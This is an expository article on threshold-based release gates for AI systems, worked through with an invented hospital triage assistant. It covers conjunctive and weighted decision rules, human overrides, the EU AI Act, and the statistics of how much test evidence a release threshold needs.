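# Threshold-based deployment gates for AI systems and the role of human overrides

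## What a deployment gate is and what counts as overriding it

A deployment gate is a checkpoint that an AI system must pass before it is released, or released to more people. Someone writes down in advance what evidence is required and what thresholds the measurements must meet, and the release goes ahead only if the system meets them. Such gates exist in software engineering, in the safety policies of companies that build the most capable AI models, and in law. They differ in who runs them and how strictly, but with all of them, someone will eventually believe the result is wrong and want to override it.

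Take an invented example. A hospital receives thousands of written messages from patients, and nurses read them in the order they arrive. The hospital wants an AI assistant to sort the messages by urgency, so that one about chest pain does not wait behind forty requests for repeat prescriptions. Its gate has four release criteria, meaning conditions that the gate checks one by one:

1. The assistant marks fewer than 1% of urgent messages as routine, shown with 95% confidence (a result this good would turn up at most one time in twenty if the true share were 1% or more).
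2. It sorts at least 90% of all messages correctly.
3. The results come from this exact version of the assistant and are at most 30 days old.
4. The hospital has tested a return to the previous version.

The gate takes in a specific version of the assistant and evidence about that version. If the supplier replaces the underlying model or rewrites its instructions, the hospital has a different system, and earlier results describe the old one. The third criterion exists for this reason. The gate compares each measurement with a threshold, the value that the measurement must reach or stay below. The result is pass, block, or hold, where hold means that release waits for more evidence or human review.

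The criterion on urgent messages should be a hard condition, meaning that failing it blocks release however good the other results are. If only 2% of messages were urgent, an assistant that marked every message as routine would sort 98% of them correctly. It would pass the 90% threshold while missing every patient who needed help quickly.

### Why pass and block are not enough

Hold is the outcome people are most tempted to leave out. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate for software that looks for faults in sensor readings. For about two weeks, the gate passed every build. Nobody had initialised one of the databases it relied on, so the checks that used this database raised errors and weren't counted. Neither of the two checks for false alarms ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate passed the builds because it found no violations among the checks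 that had produced a result.

The hospital could make the same mistake. If the file of urgent test messages fails to load, the assistant misses zero urgent messages out of zero, and a carelessly written first criterion passes it. Jeon repaired the gate by comparing the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and adding a third value, "unable to determine", which stops the build. The next build failed at once, on the same six out of eight. This is one engineer's anonymised account, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. But the flaw can be understood without relying on that account, because any rule that only counts violations will pass when nothing is tested.

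Engineers disagree about what a gate should do when the evidence is inconclusive. Jeon's repaired gate treats inconclusive evidence as a failure. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with software tools), defines a gate with the outputs "deploy", "block" and "manual". It sends inconclusive results to a person because a team may prefer to accept some of them under human oversight rather than stop every release. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) uses a hold for a different case, in which the measurement is clear but falls slightly short of the threshold, and the engineers decide what to do.

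A hold can mean that there is too little evidence to decide, which calls for more testing, or that the evidence is sufficient but the result is close to the threshold, which calls for judgement. If the gate doesn't distinguish between the two, the reviewer has to work out which applies. It is hard to tell how well reviewers do this from Maiorano's case study of a marketing assistant, because the gate held no builds in 38 test runs over four weeks. It promoted 36 and rejected two.

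### Three settings

In software delivery, the development team writes the rule, and the release pipeline (the automated steps that build, test and deliver a program) enforces it. A developer of frontier models (the most capable models of the day) writes the rule in its own safety policy, and its management enforces it. In legal authorisation, a legislature writes the rule and public authorities enforce it, often with the help of approved assessment bodies.

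The European Union's AI Act is an example of the legal kind. It requires a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market or into use. Under *Article 43*, the authority that supervises the market sometimes does the assessment itself, for instance when the police or immigration authorities will use the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation.

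The hospital assistant might face all three. The hospital's pipeline tests how the assistant sorts messages. The underlying language model's developer has its own policy on dangerous abilities. If the law classes the assistant as high-risk, it also needs a conformity assessment. Passing one gate is weak evidence about the others, because a model that could never help anyone build a weapon may still fail to recognize "my arm has felt heavy since breakfast" as urgent.

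### Where gates came from

The idea of a gate is older than AI. Managers of large engineering projects have long divided the work into phases, and after each phase a manager or board decides whether to continue. Software engineers adopted this practice under the name "quality gate", and *A DSL for Defining Feature-Level Quality Constraints* (2022) treats "stage gate" and "quality gate" as synonyms. It also cites an earlier gate that returned success, warning or fail depending on how many quality rules the code broke.

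Software releases became faster, and by 2018 a developer's change could reach customers within days or even hours, according to *Automatic Quality Assurance and Release (Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 18122)* (2018). A board can hardly meet to review every change at that pace, so the decision moved into the pipeline, where software could reject a change by comparing a number with a limit. *Can Clean New Code reduce Technical Debt Density?* (2020) describes gates that reject new code with flaws above a chosen severity, and notes that a team that wants to keep up a fast pace risks lower-quality releases. The researchers at the Dagstuhl seminar also worried that pipelines contain defects like any other software and that hardly anyone tests them. Jeon's two weeks of empty passes, eight years later, were a defect of this kind.

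An application built on a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a test produces a pass rate instead of a yes or no, and somebody has to decide what rate is good enough. Maiorano's gate required, among other things, that the marketing assistant handle at least 95% of safety tests properly. Maiorano would raise this to 99% or more for healthcare, but the study did not test that figure.

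The frontier developer Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* explains that the company committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. A week after the original policy appeared, METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which proposed that developers in general should "gate scaling on concrete evaluations".

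Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, stated its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays until they are. His main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies of this kind by December 2025.

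The hospital's thresholds mark when the assistant is good enough to use, whereas the capability thresholds in these policies mark when a model is able enough to be dangerous. A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be deployed if stronger safeguards are in place. Most of these policies are also less precise than the word "gate" can suggest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that they typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, and that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies comply.

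### Four acts called "override"

Suppose the hospital's test shows that the assistant marks 3% of urgent messages as routine, so the gate blocks it. During a flu outbreak, messages are waiting two days for a nurse, and the medical director releases the assistant anyway. This is an *override to release*. It would also be one if the gate had only held the assistant for missing evidence and the director released it before that evidence arrived. If the director put the permission in writing and limited it to two clinics and thirty days, it would be a *waiver*, which is a more careful form of override to release.

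The European Union's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* (2024) allows something similar. An authority may let a high-risk system into use before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives and health, but only for a limited period while the assessment continues. METR's 2023 proposal also had an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling past its own limits if it believed that its competitors posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing this. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. The critique *Taking control* (2023) objected that this let a company break its policy at its own discretion, with nobody outside to hold it to account. The objection about enforcement seems fair, because the disclosure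 METR asked for lets outsiders see an override but gives them no power to prevent it.

In an *override to block*, a person stops a release that the gate would allow. Suppose the assistant meets all four criteria, but a nurse reading the test messages notices that nearly all of them are in English, while a third of the hospital's patients write in other languages. The director stops the release. The gate's arithmetic was correct, but the criteria didn't cover language because the people who wrote them had not thought of it.

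With a *rule change*, nobody appears to override the gate. The hospital's committee raises the limit on missed urgent messages from 1% to 5%, and the version that failed on Monday passes on Tuesday, with no override on record. The change may be a good one, for example if the committee has learned that tired nurses miss 6% when they sort by hand and the old limit was keeping out an improvement. But a committee that moves a threshold after seeing a failed result has done what the director did in January and left less of a record. METR recognized this danger early, and its components of a good policy include a requirement that changes to the policy not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

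The last act, *rejecting an output*, happens after release. The assistant, now in daily use, marks the message about the heavy arm as routine, and a nurse moves it to the top of the queue. Under the AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They should also stay aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as too much trust in a system's outputs.

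Overrides to release, overrides to block and rule changes determine whether a version reaches patients at all, and the dispute about gates is about these three acts. A nurse who corrects the assistant decides about only one message. This is easy to confuse with the other acts because the law and engineers use the word "override" for all of them. A hospital could forbid everyone, including the director, to release a version that the gate has blocked, and still require its nurses to correct the assistant whenever it is wrong. It could even make "a nurse can change any label" a fifth release criterion.

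*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) combines both kinds of control in one design. A clinician must approve a change to a high-risk drug before the system sends any order. Software also enforces fixed limits on what the system may do, and allows exceptions only if someone has approved them in advance, for a limited time and on the record. The design is a proposal illustrated with imagined cases, but it shows that the two controls can be used together. A legal duty to let people override outputs therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should be able to override a gate.

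### The two errors

Any gate can release an unsafe system or block a safe one. A version of the assistant that misses 3% of urgent messages in actual use may pass because the test messages were clearer than those frightened patients write at night. Another version that misses only 0.4% may fail because the test contained too few urgent messages to show this with 95% confidence.

These errors affect different people. After a wrong release, a patient with a heart attack waits in the routine queue. The patient and the date will be known, and there will be an inquiry. After a wrong block, nurses go on sorting by hand and all the patients wait somewhat longer. The delay may harm some of them, but nobody will be able to identify which ones.

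A stricter threshold means fewer wrong releases but more wrong blocks. Better evidence can reduce both, though gathering it takes more resources. *AgentAssay* requires a team setting up its gate to state how often it will tolerate each kind of error. METR acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet promise tests for catastrophic risks that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

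An override is an attempt to correct one of these errors, but it can also cause the other. If the January block was a mistake, the director's override gets a useful tool to patients sooner. If the block was correct, she releases a version that should have stayed blocked. Stopping a version that has passed risks withholding one that should have been released. The director cannot tell from the gate's result whether it is correct, just as Jeon's colleagues could not tell an empty pass from a real one.

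Much depends on who decides, what they know that the gate's designers did not, and what they stand to gain. A project manager whose launch is late will find reasons to think a block is mistaken. A nurse who expects the assistant to replace her may distrust every pass. The medical director is responsible for the patients but may not be able to judge the statistics. Alternatively, the hospital can forbid anyone to release the assistant after a block, but it will then sometimes keep a safe assistant out of use.

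## How a threshold rule turns test results into a release decision

When the hospital tests a new version of its assistant, it gets one measurement for each release criterion, and the gate must combine these into a single decision. Under a conjunctive rule, the version passes only if it meets every hard condition. A weighted-score rule instead multiplies each measurement by a weight for its importance, adds the results and compares the total with one cut-off.

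The two rules can give different results when a version is good at most things and bad at one. Suppose the hospital scores a version from 0 to 1 on four qualities: 0.99 for protecting patients' data, 0.97 for speed, 0.98 for sorting routine messages and 0.60 for catching urgent ones. With equal weights, the overall score is the mean, 0.885, which passes a cut-off of 0.85. But this version misses four in ten urgent messages, and it would fail a hard condition that required a score above 0.60 for catching them.

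The hospital could give urgent messages more weight, but high scores on other qualities could still make up for missed urgent messages. If catching urgent messages counted for half of the total and the other qualities stayed at about 0.98, a version that caught only 72% of urgent messages would still pass. A weighted score makes sense where people would accept a loss in one quality for a gain in another. Nurses might accept a slightly slower assistant if its labels were clearer, but nobody would accept more missed heart attacks for a faster one.

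Each condition added to a conjunctive rule, which requires a version to pass every condition, gives a good version another way to fail. If five conditions each wrongly fail a good version 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, the gate blocks that version about 23% of the time. This is a reason to reserve hard conditions for failures that no other result can make up for.

Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, joins the two rules in one formula:

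Accept(G) = (g₁(G) ∧ g₂(G) ∧ … ∧ gₖ(G)) ∧ (q(G) ≥ θ)

Here G is the release, each g is a hard condition that is met or not, q is a quality score, θ is the threshold for that score, and ∧ means "and". In the hospital, the hard conditions could be a limit on missed urgent messages, a limit on the age of the results, and a tested way to return to the previous version. The quality score could combine overall accuracy, speed and clear labels. Good labels could then make up for slow answers, but a high q could not make up for a failed hard condition.

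Liu did this because an automated research pipeline called DRSS had put a package with four gaps and no completed dossiers into a 100-point "professional report" tier. A hard condition on completeness would have stopped the package whatever its score. Another DRSS release, whose report gave a score of 100 points, passed every automated gate even though the underlying records supported only 60 points and a failed certificate. No gate had compared the report with the records, so the formula would have helped only if someone had thought to make that comparison a hard condition. Liu has not yet tested the proposed set of rules against simpler checks.

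### Keeping a single score

Some designs keep one overall score but limit how far a strong result can offset a weak one. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index, which rates an AI agent from 0 to 100 on four dimensions. These are Evaluation (its behaviour in tests), Context (the quality of its instructions, documents and tools), Compliance (the evidence that it follows the applicable rules) and Governance (matters such as ownership, monitoring and rollback).

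The index combines the four scores with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, the scores are multiplied together and the fourth root is taken, so a low score reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average. The effect can be small, as with the hospital's four scores, whose geometric mean of 0.867 still passes the 0.85 threshold.

Bousetouane therefore adds hard blocks, which include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a tool-use breach, missing mandatory compliance evidence and too little capability for the level of risk. In the published test, any one of them caps the final score at 64, just below the 65 an agent needs for a positive verdict. If a whole dimension lacks enough evidence, the index marks the agent as incomplete and also caps its score.

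The test covered twelve agents, built from three models in two fields (healthcare and finance), each with either a weak or a full set of instructions and controls. Bousetouane calculated the index from one set of test conversations and then gave each agent an exam with different traps. Eight agents failed the exam. Six of these had triggered a hard block, but none of the six had scored above 57 before the cap, so the cap never changed a score.

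The other two agents that failed the exam both used the weakest model with the full set of controls, triggered no hard block, and were rated "ready with caveats". The healthcare agent scored only 52 on Evaluation but at least 92 on everything else, for a total of 80, the same as a finance agent that passed.

In the published table, every agent that failed the exam had scored about 52 or less on Evaluation, and every agent that passed had scored 96 or more. A minimum Evaluation score set anywhere between those values would have sorted all twelve agents correctly, but the average hid the low scores. Bousetouane reports that Evaluation alone predicts the exam results much less well than the full index, but the table contradicts this. Twelve agents is a small sample, though, and it is easy to find a threshold that works once the results are known.

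Apart from the release decision, a blended score can help developers see whether each version of an agent is better than the last. Once a hard block has capped an agent's score, the capped score stays the same even if the agent improves, so the tool also reports the uncapped score.

Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, goes further and intends the score to inform people without deciding for them. The Deployment Assurance Score is a weighted sum:

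DAS = α(1 − FDI) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − TSZ)

FDI measures how much different tests of fairness disagree about the same system. ΔFPR and ΔFNR are the gaps between demographic groups in the rates of false alarms and misses, respectively. TSZ measures how sharply the disagreement changes when someone adjusts the system's own decision threshold. The four weights add up to 1, and Alsayed assigned them by judgement. The framework's readiness classes, which range from "deployable" to "blocked deployment", are also meant to help people interpret the evidence.

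Alsayed applied the score to three versions of a face recognition model. The original scored 0.48, a version trained on more balanced batches scored 0.71, and a version with a different training method scored 0.52. The version that scored 0.71 was a clear improvement, but its miss rates still differed by 42 percentage points between demographic groups, which a reader could not tell from the total score alone.

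The total is also hard to check. The paper does not give the weights, and no set of weights between 0 and 1 can produce all three scores from the published measurements. Any such weights that give the original version a score of 0.48 give the second version at most 0.68. A reviewer who has the four measurements can work around this, but a gate that compared the total with a cut-off would base its decision on the wrong total.

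### Reading a conjunctive rule closely

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a mostly conjunctive rule that regulators and insurers could use. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score rates a particular use of a system, in one jurisdiction and one field, on five dimensions from 0 to 100:

- Risk, the expected probability and severity of harm
- Alignment, how well the system's behaviour fits human goals, professional norms and regulation
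- Externality, the effects on third parties, such as discrimination or lost jobs
- Control, how reliably people can override the system or shut it down
- Auditability, whether the logs and records are complete enough for an investigation

The rule approves the system if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ and denies it otherwise. Here, min is the lowest of the five scores (T stands for Auditability), and τ is a "threshold vector", a list of thresholds for that jurisdiction and field. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed its threshold. For example, if a safety-critical system scores 92 on Control, with an interval from 88 to 96 and a threshold of 90, the rule denies approval because the lower end of the interval is below 90. Saparning allows weighted scores only as an alternative for low-risk administrative uses.

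Saparning defines Risk as expected harm, but its rule requires a high Risk score. Taken literally, this would make it easier for a system to meet the requirement the more harm it was likely to cause, which is clearly not the intention. Externality has the same problem. Elsewhere, Saparning treats a falling Risk score as a deterioration, so the score presumably measures safety from harm, and the definition needs to be reversed.

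The formula also compares a single number, the lowest score, with a list of five thresholds. According to the accompanying text, each dimension must meet its own threshold. But if the lowest score has to reach every threshold, the strictest one applies to all five dimensions. Suppose the threshold is 95 for Control and 70 for Externality. A system that scores 96 on Control and 80 on Externality meets both thresholds, but it fails if the strictest threshold applies to every dimension, because 80 is less than 95.

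The formula has two outcomes, approved and denied. The text adds a third, "approved with conditions", for example that a human must be able to veto the system's actions. The formula doesn't specify which scores lead to this third outcome. If required evidence is missing, local policy determines whether the system is denied or goes to human review. The hospital would then either send the assistant back to its supplier or leave the decision to the medical director.

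Mistakes like these are easy to fix on paper, but software applies a rule as written. The illustrative code in Maiorano's study of the marketing assistant makes a similar mistake by treating higher response times as better, as it does with the other measurements. If the team had run that code as printed, none of the study's 38 test runs would have passed. Response times below 15 seconds would have been enough to hold 28 runs, and times below 10.5 seconds enough to reject another nine. The code would have rejected the remaining run for citing too few sources. The logged decisions show that the real gate correctly treated lower response times as better.

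### One gate in use

That study is a rare account of a conjunctive gate used over several weeks. The assistant consisted of eight cooperating agents and had not yet launched to outside customers. Whenever developers merged a change into the main version of the program, the pipeline asked the assistant a set of test questions and recorded five metrics.

| Criterion | Threshold | Rejection line | Range over 38 runs |
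|---|---|---|---|
| Task success (requests handled without a fault) | at least 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept across a research conversation | at least 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of answers stay within | under 15 seconds | not given | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests handled properly | at least 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage (answers that cite a source where they need one) | at least 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

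The gate promotes a build that meets all five thresholds. It rejects (Maiorano's term is "rollback") a build if any measurement falls below 70% of its threshold. It holds all other builds.

Maiorano describes a hold as a narrow failure, but the 70% line also allows holds for much larger failures. A build that failed a third of its safety tests would be held for review when it should be rejected. If the hospital required the assistant to catch 99% of urgent messages and copied the 70% line, a version that missed 30% of them would also be held. No build in the study scored in this range, so the study provides little evidence about whether the line is in the right place.

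The team based the thresholds on its own experience. The assistant had completed 92–95% of its tasks before the study, so Maiorano set the threshold for task success at 80% to leave a margin. The 15-second limit was based on internal users, who tended to give up when they had to wait longer. Thresholds this far below normal performance can catch a collapse, but a slow decline could continue for a long time without triggering them. Task success drifted downwards during the study, while the test bank grew from 59 questions to 133. Maiorano thinks the questions got harder, but says only a fixed set of questions could settle this.

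The gate rejected the builds in the first two runs, where evidence coverage was 50%, below the rejection line of 56%. Coverage was 100% on the third run. Both rejected builds scored 100% for task success, 100% for context and 97% for safety. The mean of the four percentages is 86.75%, so a gate that averaged them with a cut-off of 85% would have promoted both builds. The hospital's problem with the four scores therefore also arises in a real system.

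Maiorano then repeated the decisions with some of the criteria removed (ablation). The gate would have promoted all 38 builds without the evidence coverage criterion, while removing the safety criterion would not have changed any decision. Maiorano takes this as confirmation that the two rejected builds were severe failures and that evidence coverage was the best way to detect them. But the builds counted as severe failures because the gate had rejected them for their evidence coverage, so removing that criterion was bound to let them through. The ablation does show that the other four criteria did not change any decision in these four weeks.

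In a separate check, two people and a language model each judged 60 individual answers without knowing the gate's verdicts. The gate had failed 20 of the answers and passed 40. Maiorano measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The κ was 0.13 between the gate and the language model, and 0.17 and 0.00 between the gate and the two people. The second person was therefore just as likely to accept an answer the gate had failed as one it had passed. The two people agreed with each other somewhat better, with a κ of 0.36.

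Some of the disagreement is harmless. Of the 20 failed answers, 16 had taken too long and four had gone through the wrong part of the system or had a measurement fault. None of these problems was visible in the text, and Maiorano reasonably concludes that the gate and the readers were checking different things. The other disagreements are harder to dismiss because the automated checks missed faults that users would notice. The language model rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, because they were cut short, evasive or in the wrong language, or described product features that don't exist.

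Evidence from one internal system, whose own team wrote the questions and set the thresholds, shows that such a gate is practical. A typical run took about seven minutes, and each extra question added about six seconds. The evidence also shows that a conjunctive rule can stop a build that an average would have let through. It can't show that 80% or 95% was the right threshold, because that would require knowing what happened to users after release, and the assistant had no outside users yet. Maiorano notes that no promoted build led to a later rejection, but those later judgements came from the same gate.

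### When a test returns nothing

Maiorano's rule has no separate outcome for a test that did not run. A gate that has only good and bad results must treat a broken test as one or the other. Jeon's sensor software treated it as good. Treating it as bad is safer, but it leads engineers to look for a fault in the assistant when the fault is in the test.

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a gate that keeps "measured as bad" apart from "not measured". An Italian consulting firm uses it to assess systems that answer questions from a client's documents. AGO has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. The firm sets each check to one of three modes, which determine whether a failure blocks the release, sends it to a person or merely appears in the report. For each test question, the rule then works through these steps:

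1. If no check returned a result, the question is not evaluable.
2. If a blocking check failed, the outcome is block.
3. If a check that calls for review failed, the outcome is manual review.
4. Otherwise the outcome is promote.

A similar rule combines the results for individual questions into a decision about the whole version. One blocked question blocks the version. If no question could be evaluated, the version is also treated as not evaluable. If any question needs review or could not be evaluated, the version goes to a person. For example, if 999 of 1,000 test questions have good results and one result is missing, the version goes to manual review. Zeloni and colleagues call this principle "no implicit pass".

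AGO uses a language model to grade some answers from 0 to 1. If the model returns an invalid grade, AGO marks the check as failed, records the reason and sends the question to a person. It doesn't enter a zero, because that would look the same as the grade for a disastrous answer.

The rule as printed can return "promote" even when some checks never ran, because it treats a question as "not evaluable" only if no check returned a result. If six of eight checks pass and the other two never start, nothing has failed, so the outcome is promote. AGO reduces this danger by recording a result even when a check times out, but it records nothing for a check that never starts. Jeon's repair would close this gap by comparing the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run.

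AGO also has a fixed set of failures that block the release even if someone has set the check to "report only". These are leaked personal data or passwords, forbidden phrases, signs that someone has slipped instructions into the text, answers in an invalid format, and missing or wrong source documents. A team can loosen other checks by editing its settings, but it would have to change AGO itself to get around these.

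One bad answer is enough to block a release, so such a set should contain only failures that should never happen, such as the hospital's system showing one patient's message to another. Marking an urgent message as routine doesn't belong in the set because the hospital accepts a rate just below 1%. If it were included, a version that missed three of 1,000 urgent messages would be blocked even though it might well meet the criterion. Rates need a different kind of rule, and AGO has a separate statistical comparison between versions for this.

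Zeloni and colleagues do not report how often each outcome occurred in practice because the firm's client data is confidential. "Not evaluable" is a separate outcome because someone has to repair the test and run it again, whereas a block requires the supplier to improve the assistant. The distinction also matters for overrides. If the medical director releases a version that the gate blocked for missing 3% of urgent messages, she knows roughly what risk she is taking, but if the file of urgent messages never loaded, she has no figure to weigh against the delay.

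## How much evidence a threshold needs

Even if the file of urgent messages loads and every check runs, the medical director's measured rate of missed messages comes from a sample, and another sample could have given a different rate. If the assistant misses one of 150 urgent messages, the measured rate is 0.67%, below the hospital's limit of 1%. But an assistant with a true miss rate of 2% would miss at most one of 150 messages about one time in five.

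This is why the first criterion requires 95% confidence. The hospital uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of misses, to calculate a 95% upper bound. This is the true miss rate at which a result this good would occur only one time in twenty. For one miss in 150 messages, the upper bound is about 3.1%, so the version fails the criterion.

The usual textbook formula for error bars gives a bound of only 1.8% here. It assumes that the average of many observations follows a bell curve, but misses are too rare for this to hold in a small test. If the assistant misses nothing, the formula gives an upper bound of exactly zero, no matter how many messages the hospital tested. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such error bars are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

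*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) criticises the common practice of reporting test results without error bars. Maiorano's gate for the marketing assistant, for instance, compared measured rates directly with its thresholds, and its bank never held more than 133 questions. If all 133 had been safety tests, the gate would have accepted a build that passed 127 of them. A build would have had to pass at least 131 to show with 95% confidence that its true pass rate was above 95%.

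### The zero-failure rule

The simplest case is a test in which the assistant misses nothing. If its true miss rate is p and the messages are independent of each other, the chance that it catches all n urgent messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants this chance to be at most 5% for an assistant that misses 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The hospital therefore needs 299 urgent messages with no misses, which puts the upper bound at 0.997%. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models.

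If the assistant misses one message, the hospital has to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. Two misses raise it to 628, and three to 773. These numbers count only urgent messages. If 2% of all messages are urgent, the hospital must go through about 15,000 messages to find 299 urgent ones.

Suppose the hospital rounds up and requires no misses in 300. A version with a true miss rate of 1% passes about 5% of the time, as intended. But the gate also blocks most versions with a miss rate of 0.5%, and about a quarter of those with a rate of 0.1%.

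| True miss rate | Passes with no misses in 300 | Passes at least once in ten such tests | Passes with at most 12 misses in 1,941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A larger test reduces wrong blocks without letting more bad versions through (last column). With 1,941 urgent messages, the hospital can accept up to 12 misses and still have 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%. A version that misses 0.5% now passes 82% of the time. At 40 urgent messages a day, collecting this many takes seven weeks, compared with about a week for 300.

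*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests systems that learn by trial and error, calculates that 45 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The number of trials required rises steeply as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. A supplier whose assistant misses 0.9% would need a very large test to prove that it meets the hospital's criterion, and might do better to improve the assistant.

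Stricter limits also need larger tests. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, calculates that a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without a failure, and a limit of 0.001% about 300,000. The largest of the eight test suites in the study has 2,100 cases. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts would complete a 2,100-prompt test without a failure 81% of the time.

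A rate this low can still matter if enough people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At 40 urgent messages a day, a miss rate of 1% means about 146 missed messages a year, and a rate of 0.1% means about 15.

The 95% is a convention, and a hospital could instead work out how much evidence it needs from how bad each of the two errors would be. Kaur's version of this calculation takes an unacceptable miss rate and an acceptable one, such as 1% and 0.5%, and measures how much more likely a clean result is under the acceptable rate. If both rates seemed equally likely beforehand and a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the hospital needs 915 urgent messages without a miss. If it is only ten times as bad, 458 are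 enough. The hospital would have to agree on this ratio before testing, just as it does with its thresholds.

### Retries and reused tests

A 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad version applies to a single attempt. If a version misses 1% of urgent messages and the hospital tests it ten times, with 300 fresh urgent messages each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.951¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is the same if the supplier submits ten slightly different versions that are all equally bad. This can happen without cheating, because a team that fails naturally changes something and tries again.

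Public rankings have the same problem. Developers could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and publish only the best result. In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing.

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often accepted updates to prediction models are no better than the model they replace. The usual practice is to try several changes, choose the one with the best score, and accept it if it beats the current model on the same data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates accepted this way were no better than the old model on held-out data. The share was 38% to 64% among updates with a measured gain of half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% among those with a gain above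 two percentage points.

BRIDGE chooses each update on one part of the data and tests it on another. It accepts the update only if the lower bound on its gain exceeds a minimum margin. The method reduced the share of false improvements among accepted updates to 1.7% or less. In 12 clinical tasks based on past data, the share fell from 20% to zero, though these tasks came from only six sources.

The most direct remedy for retries is to limit them and divide the 5% among the permitted attempts. With ten attempts, each can have at most a 0.5% chance of passing a bad version, which requires 528 urgent messages without a miss. Good versions are also less likely to pass this longer test. One that misses 0.1% of urgent messages passes a single attempt 59% of the time, down from 74%. The hospital also needs a record of every attempt, including any that a supplier would prefer not to disclose.

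These calculations assume that each test uses new messages. If the hospital reuses the same 300, the supplier can learn from each failure what the test contains and fix how the system handles those particular messages. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that this can drastically raise the rate of wrong approvals. The obvious remedy is a new test set for every version, which *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes as the only known safe approach before its own method for reusing test data.

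Another way to reuse a test is to reveal less about the results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that propose changes to a system and keep those that score better. Its method, REUSE, hides scores and individual results from the agent and reveals only which change it accepted, if any. The agent can still learn a little from each decision, so REUSE divides its total allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions.

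The allowance shrinks quickly. With a total of 5% and eight proposed changes per round, each change in the first round gets an allowance of about 0.16%. By the tenth round, if one change has been accepted, each gets about one in 7.6 million. Sun and colleagues tested this for 200 rounds on classifying types of forest cover. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were false improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final system performed about as well as the best alternative. But the test set had at least 2,000 examples. A hospital with 300 urgent messages would soon be unable to prove any realistic improvement, and would do better to collect new messages.

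The hospital might also keep extending a test until the result looks good. Suppose it tests 299 urgent messages, finds one miss, and adds another 174 to reach the 473 required when there is one miss. If the added messages contain no misses, it passes the version. Although this seems to follow the rule, it raises the chance of passing a version that misses 1% of urgent messages from 5% to 7.6%, because the version gets a second opportunity to pass. Further extensions would raise it again. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary test after every case, and never has to stop, is certain to get a false positive eventually.

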